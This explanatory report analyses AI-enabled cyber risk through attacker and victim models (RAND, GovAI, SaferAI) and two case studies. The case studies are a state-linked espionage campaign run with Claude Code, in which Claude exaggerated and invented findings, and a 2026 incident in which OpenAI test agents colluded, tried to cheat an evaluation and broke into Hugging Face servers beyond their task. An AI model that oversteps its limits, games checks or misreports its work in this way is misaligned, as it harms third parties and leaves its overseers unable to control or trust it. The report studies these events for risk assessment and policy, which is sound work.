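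### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

In early March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The company expected a prolonged recovery. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026), and the outages affected services including banking and payments (Kahn, 2026).

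These strikes were not a misuse of AI in the sense used here, and they provide little evidence of how exposed a cloud company is to such misuse. An attacker needs to know where a data centre is and be within range to hit it with a drone. Checking customers or adding safeguards to a model would not help against such a strike, but spare capacity in another region would help a good deal. Location hardly matters to an intruder who uses an AI agent to steal passwords. The main defences against that intruder are access controls, separation between customers and quick repairs to flawed software.

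Under the MIT survey's definition, two identical data centres would score the same even if only one were in a war zone. An assessor should therefore record the two kinds of exposure separately.

### Why a low vulnerability score can mislead

An outage can do customers much the same harm whether a drone, an intruder or a faulty update causes it. The MIT panel's median vulnerability rating for infrastructure providers, which was 2 for most risks, excludes this harm because the rating covers only the providers' own vulnerability.

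Suppose a two-day outage costs a cloud company $20 million in repairs and refunds, and costs each of its 5,000 business customers $200,000. The customers lose $1 billion in total, so the provider bears about 2% of the combined loss. If half the customers had working backups elsewhere and avoided any loss, the total damage would fall by almost half, but the provider's own loss and its vulnerability score would stay the same.

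A provider that bears such a small share of the losses has the same weak incentive to prevent them as the developer in the earlier moral hazard example. Contracts and the loss of customers would increase its share, but neither covers everyone affected. Shoppers whose payments fail, for example, usually have no contract with the cloud company. ARI also warns that large data centres can destabilise a region's power supply if they suddenly disconnect from the grid. This would harm people who have no dealings with the provider.

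To measure this kind of risk, an assessor would need to know who depends on the provider, how long they can manage without it, and whether their alternatives would fail at the same time. Shared causes of failure can greatly increase the risk. If two providers each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both that day is 0.01%. If half of each provider's failures come from a flaw in software they share, the chance rises to about 0.5%, or 50 times as high. Physical attacks can also disable both a main site and its backup if the two are close together. A bank that ran its systems at one of the damaged Emirati sites and kept its backup at the other could have lost both in the same week.

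## Models that start from the attacker and the victim

The damage from a security flaw in a data centre depends partly on who finds it. A criminal might use the flaw to demand a ransom, while a state might save it for a war. The MIT survey had no role for attackers, so its ratings cannot reflect this difference. Researchers at RAND, GovAI and SaferAI have built models that start with an attacker's skill and resources and then estimate what that attacker could do to a particular kind of victim.

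### RAND's five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, examines how AI developers could protect their models' weights, or trained parameters, from theft. A thief with the weights can run the model outside the developer's control, much like someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

RAND divided attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) and defined a security level (SL) to match each one. A system at SL3, for example, should stop most OC3 operations.

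| Class and level | Resources for one operation | Typical attacker | What the matching security level involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist | Standard security products and a reputable cloud company |
| 2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | Industry best practice throughout, with weights kept only on servers |
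| 3 | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Major criminal group, terrorist organisation or disgruntled employee | Tight limits on staff access, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state support | State such as North Korea or Iran | Key protections built into hardware, four independent layers |
| 5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, state support | United States, China or Russia | Stored weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

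The classes describe operations rather than organisations. China can run an OC5 operation, but it can also run a cheap one that a company at SL2 might stop. A developer therefore has to estimate both what a state could do and how badly it wants the developer's model.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies to work out how exposed developers are. It listed 38 methods of stealing weights, from password theft to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts helped score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. If a class scored above 1 for a method, RAND generally put defences against that method in the security level matching that class. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for hobbyists, professionals and criminal groups, but feasible for states.

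The scores are for attacks on a hypothetical average technology company with only SL1 security, so they do not measure any real developer's exposure. A leading AI company probably has better defences but is a more attractive target. Each score is an estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND warned that repeated attempts raise the overall chance. If criminals made 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

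Experts largely agreed about how to stop hobbyists and individual professionals, but disagreed much more about how to stop states. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some wanted no more than a few dozen. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

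Developers have since described their own security partly in terms of the attackers they aim to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, a goal closest to SL3. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could greatly help cyberattackers, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The companies chose these goals themselves, and the goals do not show how well the protections would work against a real thief.

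Developers may fall short of such goals in practice. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' laptops. A developer that did this would not meet SL2.

The techniques behind a model are also worth stealing, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five classes of attacker to them. An employee can give away some of these techniques in a short conversation, so limiting access to a server protects them less than it protects weights.

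In RAND's scheme, the only kind of victim is the AI developer. The scheme can help a company decide how much to spend on guarding a model, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate what a thief might do with the model.

### GovAI's model of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), who work at the AI governance non-profit GovAI, follow one type of attack through to its victims in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is a malicious program that spreads between computers by itself, and they consider only those that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data.

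The chain of harm has four steps. An AI model helps someone build an "elite exploit", a program that takes control of very widely used software without the victim doing anything. A willing attacker turns the exploit into a worm. The worm damages data on many machines, and the owners of those machines and their customers lose money.

Halstead and Righetti argue that the exploit is the main obstacle. Before 2005, individual hackers often released worms that spread widely, but better security then made this much harder. In the dataset they used, the only major worms since 2009 were WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017. Both appeared within months of a leak of exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused $1 billion to $4 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

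The same history suggests that an exploit is not enough to carry out a destructive attack. Anyone could download the leaked tools, and there were far more individual hackers than states, yet North Korea and Russia launched the two destructive worms. Even North Korea's worm contained serious errors. If an AI model could write exploits but gave no help with the rest of the work, many hobbyists would probably still fail.

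For each class of attacker, the expected damage is

capability × willingness × damage

Capability is the chance that a member of the class could launch such a worm within a year, and willingness is the chance that at least one member would do so if able. Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters". The table gives the median answers in that order, assuming AI does not improve further.

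| Attacker | Willing | Can build the exploit | Can do the remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99%, 90%, 99% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1%, 0%, 1% |
| Individual professional | 85%, 85%, 99% | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% | 8%, 0%, 7% |
| Criminal or terrorist group | 4%, 60%, 90% | 6%, 1%, 25% | 33%, 5%, 50% |
| State such as North Korea | 4%, 57%, 18% | 33%, 27%, 70% | 100%, 55%, 95% |
| Leading state | 3%, 35%, 5% | 95%, 94%, 95% | 100%, 98%, 99% |

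The attackers most likely to want a destructive worm are the least able to make one. Leading states can make one but usually have little reason to, because it may spread to their own companies and allies, as NotPetya spread to Russian firms. An AI model that gave individual professionals a state's abilities would remove this accidental protection.

The largest disagreement is about criminal groups. Halstead and Righetti gave them a low score because a worm that spreads everywhere attracts police attention and is an awkward way to collect ransoms. The median superforecaster thought it 90% likely that at least one group would launch a worm if it could. This difference alone changes the estimated risk from criminal groups more than twentyfold.

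Combining the classes requires the chance that none of them attacks. If *p*ᵢ is capability times willingness for class *i*,

chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

With Halstead and Righetti's own medians, this comes to about 4% a year, nearly all of it from states. They estimate that one attack would cause roughly $10 billion to $150 billion in damage, so the expected loss would be $0.4 billion to $6 billion a year.

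They then supposed that AI models let a quarter of individual professionals build an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. If these hackers still had an 8% chance of completing the rest, the yearly chance of an attack from this class would be 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or 1.7%. If AI also raised the 8% to 50%, the yearly chance would be about 11%. Halstead and Righetti think a model good at writing exploits would probably help with the other programming too, so the higher figure is worth taking seriously.

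Even that may be too low, because the formula leaves out the number of willing attackers. Survey respondents thought there were between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professionals. If 100 of them wanted to release a worm and each independently had a 2% chance of being able to, the chance of at least one attack would be 87%, compared with 2% if only one person wanted to. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that estimating the number of attackers separately might have improved the model.

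### What the worm estimates show

Halstead and Righetti found that the imagined improvement in AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, the median chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected damage from all worms rose two to five times, to tens of billions of dollars.

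These figures are rough. The table's expert medians come from four people, and the earlier part of the survey had only eight experts and 13 superforecasters. The researchers recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the report. Unlike the panellists in the MIT survey, respondents could not revise their answers after seeing other people's reasoning.

The scenario also overstates the danger AI would pose under some release policies. It assumes that developers publish the weights without safeguards, and the formula leaves out any benefit defenders get from the same technology. Software companies could use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. Halstead and Righetti could not say which side would gain more over time.

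Some of the forecast dates already look too late. The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos. Halstead and Righetti write that models became dramatically better at developing exploits in 2026. They could not rule out that an unrestricted open-weight model as good as Mythos would reach their threshold.

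They describe victims in more detail than RAND does, separating direct victims, whose computers the worm infects, from suppliers, business customers and consumers who suffer indirectly. The indirect losses can be much larger. They cite Crosignani and colleagues, who estimated that NotPetya cost eight infected companies $1.8 billion and firms further down their supply chains $7.3 billion, so counting only the infected companies would have missed four-fifths of the loss.

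None of the eight companies was from Ukraine, although about three-quarters of the infections were there. Measuring in dollars also understates the harm to Ukrainians, because the same loss hurts a poor household or business more than a rich one. The model leaves out harm to health, so a hospital that lost its records would count as a business with repair bills and lost income.

### SaferAI's nine attack scenarios

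*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack other than worms, using RAND's classes for the attackers. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, led the project.

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Organisations with money or valuable data | Fraud by deceptive messages |
| Individual professional | Same | Data theft and extortion |
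| Individual professional | Same | Gaining access to networks |
| Criminal group | Same | Overloading online services |
| Criminal group | Small businesses with money or valuable data | Ransom attack |
| Criminal group | Large businesses with money or valuable data | Ransom attack |
| State | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage |
| State | Large infrastructure facility | Sabotage |
| Leading state | Defence, government and communications | Espionage |

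Murray and colleagues grouped targets by what attracts attackers and how their systems work. They put hospitals with banks because both hold money or valuable data, and water and power companies in another group because they control physical equipment. This grouping suits cyberattacks better than the MIT survey's sectors, which put power companies with shops. But none of the nine scenarios covers emergency services or transport, which form a fourth group.

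Pairing small targets with large ones tests whether AI lets the same attackers reach better-defended victims. A criminal group that could previously extort only small firms might be able to attack a large one, which would raise the damage from each successful attack even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

For each scenario, the expected yearly damage is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

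As in the earlier water utility example, the chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step. Murray and colleagues first used police data, company reports and past cases to estimate these values for a world in which attackers gain almost nothing from AI. They then asked how the values would change if a model could solve progressively harder tasks on two tests of hacking skill.

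Nine cybersecurity experts answered that question for one scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Surveying people about all nine scenarios would have taken much longer, so the researchers had language models play the part of experts to produce a wider set of estimates, and a human expert looked for implausible answers.

Each expert gave a range for every factor. The researchers had a computer pick a value from each of one expert's ranges, calculate the damage, and repeat this many times. They did the same for the other experts and pooled the results. Pooling preserves disagreement that an average would hide. If one expert expects losses of about $1 million and another expects $100 million, the pooled results include both possibilities instead of clustering around $50 million, which neither expert believes.

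In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models available at the time increased the estimated risk. The estimates rose significantly further for a model that could reliably solve every task in the tests. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. All four factors in the formula contributed to the increase in risk.

The human experts differed far more on quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each attack, than on chances of success. The language models gave similar answers to the experts on chances of success, but often predicted smaller increases in the quantities and were less uncertain. This lower uncertainty is not good evidence that the models' estimates are precise, especially since they differed more from the experts' on harder tasks.

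Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet. Neither test measures how well a model can deceive people, although several of the attacks involve deception. Their risk model covers only economic harm, and they assume that attackers can fully use an AI model's dangerous abilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by running a modified open-weight version. Their estimates therefore show what might happen if restrictions failed, which makes them useful for judging how much those restrictions are worth.

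### Thresholds based on the attacker

AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A threshold based on the attacker specifies who the model would help, what it would help them do, and sometimes how much effort they would still need. In the GovAI scenario, these are a quarter of individual professionals, an elite exploit and three months of work.

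OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its biological and chemical thresholds by the attacker's skill. A model reaches the "High" level if it meaningfully helps novices create a known threat, and the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The cyber thresholds depend more on the victim's defences, distinguishing automated attacks on reasonably well-protected targets from attacks on hardened critical systems.

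The choice of attacker affects which models a company restricts. Suppose 10,000 novices each try one attack a year, and a new model raises their chance of success from zero to 0.1%. That adds ten successful attacks a year. If 100 skilled groups also try one attack a year each, and the same model raises their chance of success from 20% to 40%, that adds another 20. A company that tested only whether the model helped novices would miss two-thirds of the increase. The SaferAI results suggest this could be a problem in practice, since they showed no consistent tendency for AI to help one kind of attacker most.

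Murray and colleagues object more broadly that a threshold triggers safeguards without measuring the risk, so nobody can tell whether those safeguards reduce it enough. Companies also disagree about which dangers to include. According to Halstead and Righetti, OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in economic damage, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind include cyberattacks in their frameworks, while Anthropic's 2026 safety policy leaves out cyber risk.

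### Staged access for users and defenders

Anthropic has nevertheless restricted models because of their hacking ability. In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

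In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By November Anthropic was offering one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

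Staged access sorts people by who they are and what they want to do. Under the MIT definitions, a security company and an extortionist could both be users of the same model, but only the security company should get Mythos through staged access. But Anthropic has to tell them apart, and an attacker might steal an approved customer's password or pose as a researcher. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's approval, so staged access also depends on the kind of security that RAND described.

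Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about keeping a model behind a company's safeguards and about giving vetted defenders a four-month head start before an open-weight release. The median expert and superforecaster thought each policy would reduce the risk from worms compared with immediate release, but respondents disagreed about how much. They expected safeguards mainly to stop less skilled attackers. Several doubted that four months would be long enough, and some thought the later release would cancel much of the benefit.

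WannaCry and NotPetya support the doubts about timing. Microsoft had published a patch for the main flaw one to two months before each attack, but many organisations had not installed it. A head start helps a software company write a patch, but customers such as hospitals still have to install it. Staged access treats the software company as the defender, although most of the harm falls on its customers.

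### Two risks with the same expected loss

Models of attackers and victims often produce a single figure for expected loss, which can be the same for many small crimes as for one catastrophe.

A cloud provider has a 0.05% chance each year of an attack that would cause $200 billion in losses across the economy. Separately, 1,000 clinics each have a 10% chance of an attack that would cost $1 million. The expected yearly losses are the same:

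0.0005 × $200 billion = $100 million

1,000 × 0.10 × $1 million = $100 million

If the attacks on clinics are independent, between 81 and 119 clinics suffer an attack in about 19 years out of 20, so total losses stay close to $100 million. Even if attackers hit every clinic, the total would be $1 billion, a hundredth of the MIT survey's threshold for a catastrophe. The cloud provider's customers usually lose nothing, but a successful attack would cost them twice that threshold.

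Now suppose all the clinics use the same software supplier for patient records, and each year there is a 2% chance that an attacker hits all of them through it. To keep each clinic's total risk at 10%, its chance of being attacked in a year without a supplier attack must be about 8.2%, because 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082 ≈ 0.10.

| Case | Expected yearly loss | Typical year | Chance of losing $1 billion or more |
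|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | $100 million | No loss | 0.05% |
| Clinics with independent risks | $100 million | About $100 million | Practically zero |
| Clinics with a shared supplier | $100 million | About $82 million | 2% |

Each clinic's own risk is the same in both cases, so a survey that rated clinics one at a time would give them the same score. But the health system should now expect a $1 billion loss about once every 50 years, when such a loss was practically impossible before. If the supplier served 100,000 such clinics, the same attack would cost $100 billion and reach the survey's catastrophic level.

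The expected loss may rise too. A clinic can send patients to its neighbours when it is the only one offline, but not when the neighbours are offline as well. If this tripled each clinic's loss in an attack through the supplier, the total loss from that attack would be $3 billion and the expected yearly loss would rise from $100 million to $140 million.

The NotPetya attackers spread their worm through a shared supplier by compromising accounting software that, according to Halstead and Righetti, 80% of Ukrainian firms used. The shipping company Maersk used the software in Ukraine, and the worm spread from there to the company's networks in other countries.

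The best defence also depends on which measure of risk is used. In the original example, where each clinic's loss stays at $1 million, halving the clinics' separate risks would cut the expected loss to about $60 million but leave the 2% chance of losing $1 billion unchanged. Halving the supplier's risk would cut the expected loss only to about $91 million but would halve the chance of the largest loss. An insurer that pays for ordinary attacks might therefore start with the clinics, while a government trying to prevent a nationwide failure should start with the supplier.

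## Two cyber intrusions as tests of the categories

Most of the numbers in models of attackers and victims are expert guesses, because few AI-assisted attacks have left a detailed public record. One that did is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which people used an AI model to attack other organisations. Another is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, which AI agents carried out although nobody had told them to.

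### The espionage campaign run with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, the coding agent that an extortionist had used earlier that year. That November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, whose victims included technology companies and government agencies.

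Human operators chose the targets and built a system that ran many copies of Claude Code at once. Claude then scouted networks, looked for security flaws, broke in, collected login details and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen logins, and the final choice of what to take. In a web summary with the same title, Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

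Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but the share depends on what one counts. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, the operator contributed about 4% of the working time in the first example and 5% in the second. People still made most of the decisions about whom to attack and what to steal.

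California's SB 53 does not cover cyberattacks that people meaningfully supervise. The operators approved each main stage of this attack, so the law would probably not cover a larger one of the same kind.

Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. Over the next ten days it closed accounts as it found them, worked with the authorities and notified affected organisations "as appropriate". Notifying them was more than the frameworks require, since none gives a developer a clear duty to warn victims, but Anthropic did not say how many targets it told or how quickly. By then the group had broken into several networks. It also seems to have passed its access to other teams, and closing a Claude account would not have removed those teams from the networks.

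### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account. Anthropic named no victims, gave no evidence for its "high confidence" in the attribution, and published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would let other organisations search their own networks. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". Its entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

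Anthropic also corrected its summary the next day. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, when it actually made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. The company sells AI for cyber defence and used the report to recommend it, so it had a commercial reason to present the attack as a turning point.

But Anthropic also included details that reflect poorly on it. Its product, Claude, helped someone break into government agencies. Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have logins that did not work. These admissions make the basic story more believable, though they do not confirm the 80% to 90% figure.

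It may also seem odd that a state with skilled hackers would use an American service that monitors its customers. The group relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, so a weaker attacker might have managed the same operation with the same AI. If the attribution to a state is wrong, one may already have done so. Organisations that prepare only for criminals have reason to worry whether or not the attribution is right.

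### Roles in the espionage campaign

GTG-1002, the threat actor, was also an AI user under the MIT survey's definitions. It was arguably a specialised developer and a deployer too, because it built its own attack system around Claude Code. If a government sponsored the group, that government was a governance actor, and the panel thought governance actors should help lead efforts against such attacks. Government agencies were also among the targets, so governance actors would have been on both sides of the attack.

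Anthropic was both the general-purpose developer and the deployer. As the developer, it had trained Claude to refuse harmful work, but the group got Claude to help anyway. Anthropic's monitoring of accounts, which it did as the deployer, stopped the group, though late. The case therefore gives some support to the panellist who ranked deployers above developers for cyberattacks, even though one company held both roles. Anthropic did not mention any role for a cloud host.

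The targets were affected stakeholders in the survey's terms. Some of them probably use or develop AI, but this is not known to have affected the attack. DHS's category of operators fits them better, because finance, chemicals, information technology and government services are among its 16 sectors and operators have a duty to secure existing systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

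Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

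Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Instead of giving up, the agents looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI (2026) had first described the attack as a search for the answers. The attack was pointless on either account, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents were trying to get past.

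The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also used four accounts on four outside services and broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. METR notes that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised.

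Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring caught the intrusion, and the company had cut the agents off by 13 July. It announced the attack three days later without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the team's observations were.

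The accounts conflict on how OpenAI learned of the activity. OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered it. California's attorney general, who later sued the company, alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The broadcaster KQED pointed out that even in OpenAI's version, the victim had stopped the attack days before the developer understood what was happening. In the espionage campaign, the developer raised the alarm.

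METR's findings are the best evidence about the agents' behaviour, but they have limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR stated that it had disclosed in the report every removal important to the conclusions. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts. The extent of the damage was outside their remit, so the figures for it come from the two companies.

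### One company in five roles

OpenAI trained the models, so it was the developer. It was also a deployer under the MIT definition because it ran them in an internal process, and its staff were users because they set the tasks. It managed much of the computing environment where the agents worked, as an infrastructure provider would. OpenAI was also a victim, since the agents read 956 stored secrets on its systems and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, Axios reported.

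Frameworks that divide duties between roles often rely on one organisation to catch what another misses. A developer trains a model to refuse, a deployer monitors how people use it, and a user reports anything strange. That protection is much weaker when all three are the same company. For this test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and was not running its system for monitoring agents' reasoning.

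OpenAI had left both safeguards out of the same test, and both would probably have helped. The company found afterwards that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround the model in the public version of ChatGPT cut the model's tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

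Hugging Face is harder to classify. It would be a model hosting platform under NIST's draft, and it is an AI developer under DHS's definition because it enables access to other people's models. Among the MIT roles, it is closest to an infrastructure provider because it supplies data, but it was also a deployer of AI in its own security systems and an affected stakeholder in the attack. The choice of role changes the predicted harm, because the MIT panel typically rated infrastructure providers 2 for vulnerability and affected stakeholders 4 to 5.

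### Why the break-in was not misuse

Misuse requires a person or group that intends to cause harm, and nobody has produced evidence of one here. The agents had instructions to use only one specific flaw in their target. Many noted in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help the other agents, while a few refused to take part. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

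The break-in therefore belongs with cases of AI systems acting against their users' intentions, although it had the effects of a cyberattack. In the MIT domain taxonomy, it falls outside "weapons and cyberattacks", which requires a person to use AI as a weapon. The causal taxonomy is harder to apply. The source was an AI system, but whether the outcome was intentional depends on whose goal the assessor considers. The agents used the attack as a means to their goal, but OpenAI neither expected nor wanted it.

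Hugging Face could not have classified the intrusion by intent when it most needed to act. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI came forward, the company wrote that it did not know whether the attacker was using a commercial or an open-weight model. It compared the event to the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting, and reported it to the police. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen passwords, as it would have done after a criminal attack. Knowing the intent behind an attack is of little use to the people trying to stop it, though it matters a great deal for deciding who should have prevented the attack and for any later court case.

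The case also exposes a weakness in duties that depend on a model's release. Under the EU code, companies first assess a model's risks before releasing it, and much of NIST's draft leads up to the decision whether to release. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of this attack. The California and New York laws come closer to covering this case, because they require large developers to summarize for the state any assessment of the risks from using models internally.

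The break-in suggests what misuse could look like, although it was not itself misuse. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A criminal with the same access could have destroyed data or demanded a ransom. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar ability soon. But the agents behind the attack used an exceptionally large amount of computing power, so a small group with an equally good model might not be able to repeat it.

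### California's lawsuit

After the attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The complaint does not depend on anyone having intended the attack. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

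Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. This claim has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing. But if the whole industry knew about the problem, an attack was easier to foresee, so the reply may help California's case as much as OpenAI's.

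Critch and Russell's accountability tree would divide the two sides on the same point. If a similar attack had harmed a whole society, they would classify it differently even though the facts about the agents were identical. On OpenAI's account, it would be "bigger than expected", because the harm came mainly from a research model that the company never meant to release. On California's, it would be closer to "wilful indifference", because the company knew the danger and carried on.

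California brought the case under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The first covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and the second protects rights that a whole community shares. Neither depends on whether OpenAI counts as a developer or a deployer, so a company with several roles cannot avoid liability by disputing which one it was acting in.

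In the complaint, the attorney general also makes a version of the moral hazard argument, that people and organisations with computers on the internet should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The fines alone would do little to change a company's incentives. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both. A court could count differently, and the state also wants any profits from the alleged violations.

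OpenAI's other costs have probably been much larger. It paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. A developer can therefore bear a substantial share of the losses after a public failure. This gives it a reason to be careful only if it expects to be found out. OpenAI might have faced these costs later if Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion.

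### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Deliberate attacks increased soon afterwards. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

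Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of these attacks may have involved AI, but how many did is uncertain. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

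These warnings provide little evidence about which kinds of victim suffered most. The Japanese figures come from a privacy regulator, so they will include a clinic that lost patient records but may miss a factory that stopped work without losing any personal data. The FBI's warning covered the sectors that attackers were targeting, which may not be the sectors where they succeeded. The British finding is the most informative, because it suggests that weak basic security mattered more than an organisation's place in the AI supply chain. A small water utility and a small charity could both be easy victims, although the frameworks put them in different categories.

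Resold access and open-weight models weaken developers' duties in different ways. When someone resells access, the developer still runs the model and can watch for suspicious behaviour, but checking customers' identities achieves less because the account is not in the attacker's name. With an open-weight model, the developer can neither check who the users are nor monitor what they do.

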